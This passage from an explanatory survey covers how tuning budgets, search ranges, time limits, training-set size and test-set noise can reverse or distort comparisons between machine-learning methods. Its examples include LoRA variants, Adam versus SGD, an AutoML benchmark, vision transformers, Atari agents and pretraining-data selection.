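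The table shows part of this search for Gemma-3-1B, a small language model from Google. The scores are average accuracies on two mathematics benchmarks over three runs, with a batch size of 64. MiLoRA is a variant that starts from the weakest components of W.

| Learning rate | LoRA | MiLoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12% | 11.25% | 13.67% |
| 0.000063 | 13.23% | 15.54% | 18.11% |
| 0.0002 | 17.54% | 19.56% | 20.68% |
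| 0.00063 | 20.46% | 19.60% | 19.11% |
| 0.002 | 13.33% | 13.65% | 9.57% |
| Best rate for each method | 20.46% | 20.03% | 20.68% |

PiSSA leads LoRA by 4.55 points at the lowest learning rate shown, but by only 0.22 when each method uses its best rate, which is well within the variation between runs. MiLoRA goes from 2.13 points ahead of LoRA to slightly behind. At the lower rates, PiSSA scores about as well as LoRA does at three times the rate. Most of PiSSA's apparent advantage there therefore comes from learning faster at a given rate, and raising LoRA's rate can close the gap.

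Lee and colleagues trace this to how steep the loss is at the start of training, which is h in the valley example. On Qwen3-0.6B, the loss along its steepest direction was about 10 times as steep for PiSSA as for LoRA, and PiSSA's best learning rate was about a tenth of LoRA's. For LoRA-GA, which sets its starting matrices from the gradient, the loss was up to 100 times as steep as for LoRA, but the best learning rate was one-eighteenth of LoRA's, so the relation is only approximate. It also does not cover variants such as DoRA that can start at the same point as LoRA but then train differently.

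With tuned learning rates, all ten methods finished within 0.84 points of one another on Qwen3-0.6B. LoRA-GA, which a very low shared learning rate could have favored, came second, at most 0.82 points ahead of LoRA. When fewer methods were compared on larger models, the gaps ranged from 0.43 points for Llama-2-7B on mathematics to 1.81 for Llama-2-13B. PiSSA trailed LoRA by up to 1.67 points at low ranks but led by 0.33 at rank 256.

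*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) was a second, broader re-evaluation, with more than 3,000 experiments on 20 variants across 22 language and image tasks. Learning rate mattered more than any other hyperparameter, and with suitable settings LoRA matched or beat most of the variants.

Neither study rules out a better variant. Lee and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters. They also point to LoRA-One, a method they did not test, whose developers reported a gain of about 2% after a thorough search over learning rates. A variant may also have benefits that accuracy on the new task does not measure, such as preserving more of what the model learned in pretraining.

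## How the number of tuning trials changes the winner

When researchers report a method's best score from tuning, each extra trial is another chance of a high score, so the result depends on the number of trials as well as on the method. Searching over learning rates erased most of the reported gains of the LoRA variants. But a search can also create a false gain if one method gets more trials than another or a better range of settings.

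### The expected best of n trials

Suppose that an experimenter picks n configurations independently at random and trains a model under each. Let V be the validation score of one such configuration, and let F(v) be the probability that V is at most v. The best of the n scores is at most v only if all n scores are, so

P(best of n ≤ v) = F(v)ⁿ.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, used this to calculate E(n), the average best score to expect from n trials:

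E(n) = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ].

The sum covers every possible score v, and the bracket is the probability that the best trial scores exactly v. Researchers call a plot of E(n) against n a *tuning curve*. If scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b, the formula simplifies to

E(n) = a + (b − a) × n/(n + 1).

In a hypothetical comparison, the scores of method A's configurations are uniformly distributed between 70 and 80, and those of method B's between 60 and 82. After n independent random tuning trials, the expected best score is 70 + 10n/(n + 1) for A and 60 + 22n/(n + 1) for B. A therefore has the higher expected best score with fewer than five trials, the two tie at five, and B leads with more than five.

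| Trials for each method | A's expected best | B's expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 76.7 | 74.7 |
| 5 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| 10 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| 20 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| 100 | 79.9 | 81.8 |

On average, A leads below five trials, the methods tie at five, and B leads above that. B's best configuration beats A's, but A is easier to tune, so the right choice depends on how many trials the user can run. Even with 20 trials each, A still finds the higher score in about 10% of searches.

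If a method's configurations have scores spread evenly between 70 and 80, its expected best score is 79.5 after 20 random trials and 75.0 after one. Two identical copies of the method would therefore differ by about 4.5 points on average if one got 20 trials and the other got one. The copy with 20 trials would win 20 out of 21 such comparisons. In practice, a baseline's single trial usually uses published default settings rather than random ones. These defaults may be better than average on a familiar task and worse on a new one.

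When two methods get unequal numbers of tuning trials, the comparison can still support a conclusion if the method with fewer trials wins. Dodge and colleagues point out that giving that method more trials would not change the result. If the other method wins, the cause could be the method, the extra trials or both.

They found a real crossing like the invented one when they tuned two text classifiers, logistic regression and a convolutional network, to sort sentences from film reviews into five levels of sentiment. Each had 50 random trials. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy up to about 10 trials, and the network did better after that. After 50 trials, the best scores were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. But counting trials leaves out how long each one takes. One trial took 39 seconds for the network on a graphics processor and 1.56 seconds for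 logistic regression on an ordinary processor, so all 50 trials of logistic regression took as long as two of the network's.

When the team measured the budget in time, the best of three ways of representing words changed twice as the budget grew. Simple word vectors were best for budgets under two hours. Between about six hours and a day, the best choice was to use the outputs of ELMo, a pretrained language model, without changing its weights. With ten days, fine-tuning ELMo was better. An earlier study had recommended leaving ELMo's weights unchanged, but these results support that advice only for the middle range of budgets.

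### Estimating the curve from one search

An experimenter can draw a tuning curve from a single random search. The original method takes the scores from that search and replaces the probabilities in the formula with the observed shares. Suppose three trials scored 70, 74 and 78. For n = 2, their weights are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, so the estimate is 75.8.

This is the same as drawing two of the three scores with replacement, so one trial can count twice. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this makes the estimate too low on average. Their alternative averages the best score over every pair of different trials, which gives 76.7 here. In a simulation based on real tuning results, the original estimate from 25 trials put the wrong one of two document classifiers ahead on average when n was between 20 and 25.

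A reply by Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), agreed that the original estimate is biased but defended it because the unbiased version varies more from one search to the next. When they repeatedly drew 15 to 30 trials from 100 real ones, the unbiased version led to the wrong choice between two models more often than the original did.

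Neither estimate is reliable with few trials. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) drew two samples of 25 trials for the same pair of document classifiers. The more complex classifier overtook the simpler one after 13 or 20 trials in one sample, depending on the estimate, but never did in the other. The bootstrap, a common way to measure uncertainty by resampling the data, does not solve this, because resampling cannot produce a score above the best one observed. Tang's team found that 95% bootstrap confidence intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by n = 20.

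Lourie and colleagues instead calculate upper and lower limits for F(v) that hold at all scores simultaneously with a chosen probability. Raising both limits to the power n gives a confidence band for the whole tuning curve. An 80% band contains the entire true curve in 80% of searches, as long as the trials are independent and the scores vary continuously.

They also recommend plotting the median best score instead of the mean, and this choice can change the winner. After four trials in the invented comparison, A has the higher mean, 78.0 to 77.6, while B has the higher median, 78.5 to 78.4. B's mean is lower because its unlucky searches end with much worse scores.

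Useful confidence bands need many trials. In the experiments, an upper limit for the first k trials at 80% confidence took about 6.25 × k trials, so a search of 48 trials covers only the first seven or eight. A search of that size still gave strong evidence that the language model DeBERTaV3 beats its predecessor, DeBERTa. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) instead assumes a shape for the curve. Near the best settings, the loss is roughly quadratic with random noise, which leads to a four-constant formula for the best scores. One of the constants is the average performance of the best possible configuration.

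The number of trials a model needs also depends on its size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to language models with 4 to 34 million parameters. No scaling law was visible with 4 or 16 configurations per model size. It was visible but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256.

Small models were harder to tune because a smaller share of their configurations worked well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. For a 95% chance of finding at least one such configuration, the small model therefore needs 37 random trials and the large one needs 10. Giving every size the same few trials leaves the small models less well tuned, which can distort the trend across sizes.

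### The search range

The number of trials means little without the range of settings they come from. Suppose an experimenter in the invented comparison knows method B well and leaves out the settings that score below 71. B's scores now lie between 71 and 82, and it leads A from the first trial, 76.5 to 75.0, although the method has not changed. A range that left out B's best settings would lower B's results instead, and more trials from that range would not fix the problem.

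Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, found a way to check whether a search range is too narrow. Some optimizers contain others as special cases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient. Momentum adds a share of the previous update, and with that share set to zero it is SGD. Adam's update, leaving aside its early correction, is

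η × m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate, m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is much larger than √v, the denominator is almost constant, and Adam behaves like momentum with a learning rate proportional to η/ε. With enough tuning, Adam should therefore never do worse than momentum, and momentum should never do worse than SGD.

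SGD had beaten Adam in two earlier comparisons that tuned fewer settings. In 2017 Wilson and colleagues reported that Adam did worse than SGD on every task they tried, but they had tuned only the learning rate and its decay. Choi and colleagues reproduced this result on an image classifier. When they also tuned ε and the momentum setting, all four optimizers they tested had nearly the same test error. In a 2019 benchmark that tuned only the learning rate, SGD beat Adam on a language model trained on *War and Peace*. Tuning all the settings reversed the order, with Adam first, momentum second and SGD last.

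Most researchers left ε at a default such as 10⁻⁸, but its best values across four tasks spanned ten orders of magnitude. The study's best ImageNet result came from Nadam, a variant of Adam, with ε = 9,475.

Giving every optimizer the same numerical search range is unfair, because settings with the same name can work on different scales, as the learning rates of Lion and AdamW do. Choi and colleagues chose a separate range for each optimizer after preliminary searches, and checked that the best values did not lie at the edge of the range. But preliminary searches are also tuning, as is researchers' past experience with a popular method, and the reported number of trials includes neither. Dahl and colleagues therefore argue that the definition of a training algorithm should include its tuning procedure and search range.

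*How much progress have we made in neural network training?* (2020) argues that comparisons based on random search can overemphasize tuning and make optimizers look worse than they are in practice. This is a fair objection to judging a method by its average random configuration, but it does not justify a comparison that fixes an important setting at a poor value for one method.

### A formal defense against convenient ranges

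In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) also reproduced Wilson's result, then removed Adam's disadvantage by changing the search range for ε. They noted that a significance test would not have caught the problem. Such a test measures how much scores vary within the chosen search, not how much they would change under another reasonable search.

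Their formal argument imagines a demon who wants to mislead a researcher. The demon can choose the search ranges and random seeds, run as many searches as fit into an expected time t, and delete any results it dislikes. Let p be the statement "optimizer J beats optimizer K", and let Bp mean that the researcher concludes p. The symbol ◇ₜ before a statement means that the demon has a strategy certain to make it true within that time. The researcher is safe from contradiction if

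not (◇ₜ Bp and ◇ₜ B(not p)).

In other words, the demon must not be able to bring about both conclusions. A cautious researcher can ensure this with a stricter rule, B*:

B*p = Bp and not ◇ₜ B(not p).

Under this rule, the researcher concludes p only if the results support p and the demon could not have produced results supporting "not p". The demon therefore cannot get this cautious researcher to conclude p with one strategy and "not p" with another, because any strategy that could produce results supporting "not p" would rule out concluding p.

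No one can check every strategy, so Cooper and colleagues propose a practical version for random search. The researcher runs K × R trials, divides them into R groups of K, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. They prove that this is safe if

R ≥ √(t × e^(γK) / K),

where γ limits how much the allowed search ranges can differ. More exactly, no range may make any set of configurations more than e^γ times as likely as another range does. R grows only with the square root of t, so an honest researcher can defend against a demon with far more computing time.

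The defense requires many more trials as γ grows. In the formula, for groups of 10 trials, the term with γ multiplies the required number of groups by about 1.6 if γ is 0.1, but by about 148 if γ is 1. The defense is therefore practical mainly when researchers already agree on roughly where to search, which they did not in the dispute over Adam.

For their own test, the team used a looser rule. They ran 200 trials for each optimizer, drew 10,000 random subsets of 11 results, and used the majority result in each subset. About 79% of the subsets contradicted the claim that SGD beats Adam, and 83% contradicted the claim that momentum beats Adam. A researcher who required 75% agreement would reject both claims, while one who required 90% would conclude nothing. The defense protects against contradictory conclusions but does not guarantee correct ones. This test also still depended on a range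 for ε that the team had found in a preliminary search.

### A time limit that one system ignored

Researchers who compare automatic tuning systems often limit time instead of trials. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, describe how this went wrong in a test of their own AutoML system, Orcetra. AutoML systems try many kinds of model and settings on a dataset and keep the best. The test compared Orcetra with two established systems, AutoGluon and FLAML, on 513 datasets with 60 seconds for each. Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%.

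The comparison had two serious faults. Orcetra checked the clock only before starting each model and let the model finish, so it used a median of 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. It also scored every candidate on the test set and reported the highest score, while the other two systems chose their models on training data and used the test set once.

Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults and repeated the comparison on a random sample of 143 datasets. This time, Orcetra chose its model using a validation set, a separate process enforced the deadline, and each system got an equal share of the machine.

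| Best score on the same 143 datasets | Original test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Orcetra | 59.4% | 34.3% |
| AutoGluon | 19.6% | 27.3% |
| FLAML | 11.2% | 28.0% |
| Tie | 9.8% | 10.5% |

In direct comparisons, Orcetra now beat FLAML on 73 datasets and lost to it on 62, and it beat AutoGluon on 68 and lost to it on 62. Both results are consistent with chance. Even this test slightly favored Orcetra, because its median time was still 72 seconds.

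Zhang and Zhao measured the effect of choosing a model on the test set by scoring the same searches in two ways on 104 datasets. Orcetra won on 37.5% of the datasets when its model was chosen on the test set and 32.7% when it was chosen on the validation set, a difference of 4.8 points. They attribute most of the remaining drop to unequal computing time.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. In an earlier test with a 30-second limit, Orcetra and FLAML used nearly the same median time, yet Orcetra won on 78.4% of the datasets. An advantage of about five points from the test set seems too small to explain that win rate. The corrected test covered only the 60-second limit.

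The effect of unequal time showed more clearly, again by accident, when Zhang and Zhao reran the 131 regression datasets to test a new feature. Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91, although its scores were identical on 117 of the datasets. The machine was busier during the second run. AutoGluon and FLAML kept closer to their time limits and so tried fewer models, while Orcetra took longer.

Even a strictly enforced time limit doesn't give every method the same number of trials. In *TabBioMed* (2026), Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues tested 23 models on biomedical data, giving each search the same time limit and up to 100 tuned configurations. They caution that these are "not equally exhaustive searches", because a slow model may complete far fewer trials before time runs out.

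### The winner's curse

A winning score also tends to be too high because it is partly due to luck, an effect called the *winner's curse*. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) proves that even if every score is right on average, the highest one is, on average, at least as high as the true value of the best candidate.

The 4.5-point gap between the identical methods could come from real differences between configurations. The version with 20 trials would then also do better on new data, but because of its tuning, not its method. If the scores varied only because the validation set was small, the gap would disappear on new data. A fresh test set therefore corrects for noise in the validation scores but not for unequal tuning.

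A more exact version of the earlier √(log k / n) rule gives a rough upper limit for the luck in a winning score. If K candidates are equally good and their scores have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the best score is too high by at most about

σ × √(2 ln K).

For models with 75% accuracy and 6,000 test examples, σ is about 0.56 percentage points. With 40 candidates, the limit is about 1.5 points, which is enough to decide many published comparisons.

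In the Orcetra study, the formula predicted an average gain of 1.30 points across the classification datasets, but choosing on the test set instead of the validation set raised the reported accuracy by only 0.27. Part of the reason is that all the candidates were scored on the same test examples, so an unusually easy test set raises every score and gives no candidate an advantage. The two figures also measure slightly different things, because the measured gain is relative to the model chosen on the validation set, which is already better than a typical candidate. The measured gain was zero on about two-thirds of the datasets and reached 3.25 points on one.

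The winner's curse also affects the evaluation of language models when researchers search for a better prompt on benchmark questions and then report the best score. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a correction called SIREN, which is meant to estimate how well the whole procedure of searching and then using the result would perform on new questions.

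SIREN starts after the search has ended, with a fixed shortlist of prompts and a separate pool of questions. It repeatedly splits the pool in two, using one part to give each prompt a weight and the other to measure the weighted average score, then averages the results over all the splits. It gets confidence intervals by randomly reweighting the questions, without running the search again. These intervals include the uncertainty in both choosing a prompt and scoring it.

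In tests on MMLU-Pro with eleven open-weight models, correcting for selection could change whether a tuned prompt appeared better than the default. But the correction's guarantees apply only to a fixed shortlist of prompts with smooth weighting, not to a rule that always picks the top scorer. With the weights used in the main experiments, two prompts that score 80% and 70% get weights of about 52% and 48%, so the estimate is close to the shortlist's average and can be well below the performance of the prompt a developer would use.

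## Rankings that change with the size of the training set

In most of the comparisons so far, every method had the same fixed amount of training data. Changing that amount can reverse a ranking even if every method is well tuned and trained for long enough.

The final error of a method often falls with the number of training examples, n, roughly as

error = c + a × n^(−b).

Here c is the error that the method approaches with unlimited data, a sets how far the error is above c when data are scarce, and b sets how quickly that gap closes. If b is 1/2, quadrupling the number of examples halves the gap.

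In an invented comparison, method A has an error of 0.20 + 0.5/√n and method B an error of 0.10 + 1.5/√n.

| Training examples | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| 100 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 400 | 0.225 | 0.175 |
| 10,000 | 0.205 | 0.115 |

A does better with 25 examples, the two tie at 100, and B does better with 10,000. The curves meet where B's extra penalty for scarce data, 1.0/√n, equals the 0.10 difference between the floors. Small changes in the floors move this point a long way. Raising B's floor from 0.10 to 0.15, for example, would move it to 400 examples.

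Only more data would reveal B's advantage to an experimenter who has 25 examples. Longer training would not help, because each point on a learning curve already comes from a finished run.

### Why simple models often lead at first

A well-known case compares naive Bayes and logistic regression, two methods for sorting items into classes, such as emails into spam and other mail. Naive Bayes measures how often each word appears in each class, then combines these frequencies as if the words occurred independently. Logistic regression gives every word a weight and adjusts all the weights together to fit the labels. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, argued that logistic regression has the lower error rate when training data is plentiful, but that naive Bayes can approach its own, higher limit with far fewer examples.

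The error floors differ because of naive Bayes's independence assumption. If two words always appear together, naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice, while logistic regression can split one weight between them. With yes-or-no features, both methods add one weight per feature, so logistic regression can represent any rule that naive Bayes can and, given unlimited data, should do at least as well.

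Naive Bayes learns faster because it estimates each frequency separately. Suppose there are d features and two classes, with n training examples of each class. By a standard inequality for averages, all 2d estimated frequencies are within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ ln(4d/δ) / (2ε²).

For a 95% chance that every estimate is within 0.1, this gives about 450 examples per class for 100 features and 680 for 10,000 features. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of d. For logistic regression, which fits all its weights jointly, the corresponding guarantee requires a number of examples proportional to d.

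Even when each estimated frequency is close to correct, small errors across thousands of them can add up to a wrong label. The argument therefore holds only if most examples also lie well away from the boundary between the classes. It doesn't determine where the curves will cross, and if the features are independent, the two curves have the same floor.

Ng and Jordan found the predicted pattern in repeated experiments. Xue and Titterington ran their own experiments and simulations, and replied in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”* that the two regimes "may not be so reliable". The theory is better read as a reason to expect rankings to reverse as the training set grows than as a rule for choosing a classifier from the number of examples.

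Decision trees show a similar pattern against logistic regression. A tree splits the data repeatedly by testing one feature at a time, so it can fit complicated boundaries, but each split leaves fewer examples for the next. *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression for Learning Rankings* (Perlich and Provost, 2002) cites an earlier comparison on 32 datasets in which logistic regression had a 7% lower average error than C4.5, a standard tree program.

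Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003), in *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, drew learning curves for 36 datasets and found that logistic regression was better for smaller training sets and trees for larger ones. The order often changed within a single dataset as they increased the number of training examples. Which method performs better on average across many datasets therefore depends partly on how large those datasets are.

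### How often real curves cross

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen trained several simple classifiers on small subsets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested them on 10,000 other images. They included a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with straight boundaries, and k-nearest neighbors, which gives an image the most common label among the training images closest to it.

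| Training images | Linear support vector machine | k-nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per digit | 41.9% | 41.9% |
| 5 per digit | 69.4% | 65.1% |
| 10 per digit | 75.1% | 70.1% |
| 50,000 in total | 94.8% | 97.1% |

Nielsen did little tuning and warned against treating this as a serious comparison, so the crossing may partly reflect the settings. Two large databases provide better evidence. The first, *LCDB 1.0* (Mohr, Viering and colleagues, 2023), contains learning curves for 20 classifiers on 246 datasets, starting at 16 examples and averaged over 25 ways of dividing the data.

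How often the classifier that started behind finished ahead varied widely between pairs of classifiers. Gradient boosting and random forests, which both combine many decision trees, often started behind and then overtook other classifiers. The perceptron, a very simple linear classifier, was often overtaken and rarely overtook others.

The second database, *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), covers 32 classifiers and 265 datasets, with four times as many training-set sizes per curve as the first. About 15% of its curves departed significantly from the usual shape, in which error keeps falling and each additional example helps less than the one before. In some of these curves, error rose as the training set grew.

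Unusual curve shapes were concentrated in certain methods. Only 1.5% of the curves for CatBoost, a form of gradient boosting, had one, compared with 37.7% for linear discriminant analysis, an older statistical method. The error of linear discriminant analysis often peaked when the number of training examples was close to the number of features. If it were used as a baseline at that size, it would look weaker than it does with either less or more data.

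Some peaks had a trivial cause. A small neural network did badly at certain training-set sizes because the last batch of each epoch contained only one or a few examples. With batches of 200, for example, a training set of 201 leaves one example in the last batch. The peaks disappeared when Yan and colleagues standardized the features, giving each the same mean and variance, which makes training more stable.

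TabNet, a neural network for tables of data, was the most irregular method, with 74.3% of its curves affected. Its error tended to drop abruptly at small training-set sizes and settle at larger ones, where it performed well. Yan and colleagues suspect that its default settings suit large datasets but not small ones. They used default settings throughout, so tuning at each size might remove some of the crossings and irregularities in both databases.

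Crossings also make successive halving less reliable. This common shortcut tests all the candidates on a small sample, drops the worst, and repeats with more data until one remains. In an earlier version of their study, Yan and colleagues applied it to five classifiers whose curves often cross. When the search started with 16 examples, it missed both the best and the second-best classifier in about 80% of cases. Starting with 59 examples worked better. For five classifiers whose curves rarely cross, the shortcut almost always found one of the top two.

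Fitting a formula to the early part of each curve and using it to predict the rest is also unreliable. Mohr and colleagues compared 15 formulas and found that those with four constants usually predicted best, ahead of the three-constant power law used above. But when they had 80% of the training data, the last error they had measured was the best predictor of the final error.

### Vision transformers

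The ranking of two kinds of image classifier, convolutional networks and vision transformers, reverses as the training set grows, and this reversal had a large influence on the field. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and has to learn most of the relations between them from data.

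Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the vision transformer in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). When they pretrained it on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, it did worse than convolutional networks of similar size. After pretraining on about 300 million images from a private Google collection, their largest model reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for a leading convolutional network pretrained on the same collection. Many readers concluded that vision transformers need enormous datasets.

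Later training recipes weakened that conclusion. In *Training Data-Efficient Image Transformers & Distillation Through Attention* (2020), Touvron and colleagues trained a vision transformer the same size as one of the originals on ImageNet alone and reached 83.1% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for the original. They relied heavily on data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and other ways to limit overfitting. Dosovitskiy's team had tuned some basic settings to limit overfitting on the smaller datasets, but their recipe was weaker.

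Augmentation helps most when data are scarce. Nielsen also trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, with and without copies of the digits shifted by one pixel. With ten images per digit, the copies raised accuracy from 86.5% to 92.1%. With the full training set, they raised it only from 99.1% to 99.3%. An experimenter who chose settings on the full set could reasonably leave augmentation out, which would then lower the network's accuracy on the small set.

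Convolutional baselines had also been weak. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou showed in *ResNet Strikes Back* (2021) that a modern training recipe raised ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, to 80.4% on ImageNet, about four points above its usual score. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith and colleagues pretrained convolutional networks on a much larger dataset of about 4 billion images, and the networks matched vision transformers trained with similar compute.

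The ranking in the original study did reverse with the recipes it used. But whether one design overtakes the other, and at how many images, depends on how well each recipe suits the amount of data.

### Two hours of Atari

In reinforcement learning, an agent trains on its own experiences, and a baseline tuned for plentiful experience can do badly with little. Rainbow is an agent that learns to play Atari video games by storing its experiences and repeatedly learning from samples of them. Its designers tuned it for 50 million steps per game. The Atari 100k test allows only 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play.

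Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues introduced this test in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), along with SimPLe, an agent that learns to predict a game's next frames and then practices inside its own predictions. SimPLe beat Rainbow on most games. The result seemed to show that learning a model of the game makes much better use of limited experience, especially since the team described its version of Rainbow as highly tuned.

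Rainbow's standard settings show how badly a configuration can fit such a short run. The agent collects 20,000 steps before it starts learning, then updates its weights once every four steps. In 100,000 steps, it makes

(100,000 − 20,000) / 4 = 20,000 updates.

Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides changed these settings in *When to Use Parametric Models in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019). Their version of Rainbow started learning after 1,600 steps and updated its weights at every step, making 98,400 updates from the same experience. It scored higher than SimPLe on 17 of the 26 games.

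They also made the network smaller and changed how far ahead the agent looked when learning from rewards, so the extra updates may not explain the whole improvement. Kielak tested the effect of extra updates more directly in *Do Recent Advancements in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Improve Data Efficiency?* (2020). Updating Rainbow more often was enough to match or beat existing model-based agents, with much less computation.

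The version of Rainbow that van Hasselt's team retuned had a slightly higher median score than SimPLe, about 16% of human performance against 14%, but SimPLe had the higher mean, 44% against 29%, because it did very well on a few games. Agarwal and colleagues later found, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), that the usual handful of runs per game is too few to measure small differences in the median reliably.

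The retests undermine the original explanation for SimPLe's lead. Both agents had the same amount of experience in the game, but SimPLe could also train in its learned model for as long as its developers chose, while Rainbow made few updates from each stored experience. When Rainbow made more updates, most of SimPLe's apparent advantage disappeared, even though Rainbow had no model of the game.

### Small runs for choosing pretraining data

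Developers of language models often choose a dataset by training a small model on each candidate, then train a large model on the dataset that gave the best result. This assumes that the ranking will not change with scale, although the gains from a better optimizer, for example, can shrink as models grow.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by pretraining 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. Each full run used 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla-optimal ratio. The team ranked the datasets by the largest models' average accuracy on ten benchmarks, then checked how often results from smaller models correctly predicted the better dataset of each pair.

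Rankings from models with 150 million parameters were correct for about 80% of dataset pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 were ranked incorrectly. Each small run used 15% of the parameters and 15% of the tokens of a large one, and therefore about 2% of the compute (0.15²).

The success rate depended strongly on the benchmark. Very small models were enough to predict the order on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but even fairly large ones gave predictions little better than guessing on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Scoring the small models by the probability they gave to the correct answer often helped, because this probability can rise long before the correct answer becomes the model's first choice and accuracy improves. With such measures, the team could predict more than 80% of choices on several benchmarks using 0.01% of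 the target compute.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to models of several sizes, and none led to better decisions for the same compute than a ranking at one size, even though extrapolation should in principle catch datasets whose curves cross. Unfinished runs also did as well as finished runs that used the same compute. Unlike in the earlier cases of unfinished schedules, all the datasets here were at the same point in the same schedule, so they probably suffered a similar penalty.

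*DataDecide* used one set of hyperparameters for all datasets at each model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that developers will tune the large model to whichever dataset they choose, so each dataset should be compared at its best settings. They showed that the learning rate of the small run can change which dataset ranks first.

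One experiment compared DCLM, a large collection of web text, with a version that had stricter removal of repeated text, by training a 125-million-parameter model on each. The original gave a lower loss and better benchmark scores at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both measures at a slightly higher rate.

A single training step shows how this can happen. With learning rate η, the improvement in validation loss is approximately

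ηg − η²h/2,

where g measures how well the training gradient lines up with the direction that helps on the validation data, and h measures the curvature of the loss along the step. Let dataset A have g = 1.0 and h = 8, and dataset B have g = 0.9 and h = 4. At η = 0.01, A gives the larger improvement, 0.0096 against 0.0088. At η = 0.1, B does, with 0.07 against 0.06. The order changes at η = 0.05.

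Wang and colleagues recommend lowering the learning rate for the small runs to between a tenth and a hundredth of the usual one, which makes the curvature term negligible. They tested this on 23 datasets, with target models of up to 1 billion parameters tuned separately for each dataset. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 (1 would mean identical rankings). At rates below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92 for all three small models tested.

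When developers carried only the top few datasets forward, choosing them at the standard rate could raise the large model's final loss by more than 0.25. For comparison, training the billion-parameter model in the earlier example on four times as much data lowered its loss by only 0.14.

The evidence for choosing data with models deliberately undertrained at a low learning rate comes mainly from experiments, along with a proof for a simplified kind of network. The single-step formula does not justify the practice. In the example above, the low rate favors A, but B gives the larger improvement when each dataset has its best rate (0.10 against 0.06). The experiments covered only runs that see each text once, so they don't show how to choose data for repeated passes over limited text. A low rate is also useful only for ranking datasets. The same model would be too undertrained to serve as a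 fair baseline for a new training method.

### Noise from a small test set

Researchers who have little training data often have little test data too, and can then mistake noise for a difference between methods. If a model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its score on n independent test examples is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

When a model scores 80% accuracy on 300 test examples, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 4.5 points either way. If two such models have separate test sets, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is 3.3 points.

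Testing both models on the same examples usually helps, because only the examples on which exactly one model is right affect the difference. If A alone is right on a share u of them and B alone on a share v, the standard error of A's lead is

√((u + v − (u − v)²)/n).

Suppose A leads by 4 points on 300 examples. With u = 7% and v = 3%, the standard error is 1.8 points and the lead is fairly convincing. With u = 17% and v = 13%, the standard error is 3.2 points, so the same lead could easily be due to chance.

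Noise this large can hide a crossing. In the invented comparison at the start of this section, the curves cross at 100 training examples, and B leads by 2.9 points at 200. If each method is tested on its own set of 300 examples, the standard error of that lead is 3.4 points. Each method would need about 1,600 test examples for the lead to be twice its standard error.

A larger test set does not remove the variation between training runs. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) simulated how this variation affects research in medical imaging, where test sets often have a few hundred patients or fewer. They calculated the probability that the higher-scoring method is really no better than its rival, and treated anything above 5% as a concern.

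They assumed that retraining a model with a new random seed changes its score with a standard deviation of 1 point, a typical value in studies that had trained the same model repeatedly. Under that assumption, even a 6-point lead in classification accuracy left a risk above 5% when the test set had fewer than 300 cases. Leads of about 1 point were unreliable with a test set of any size.

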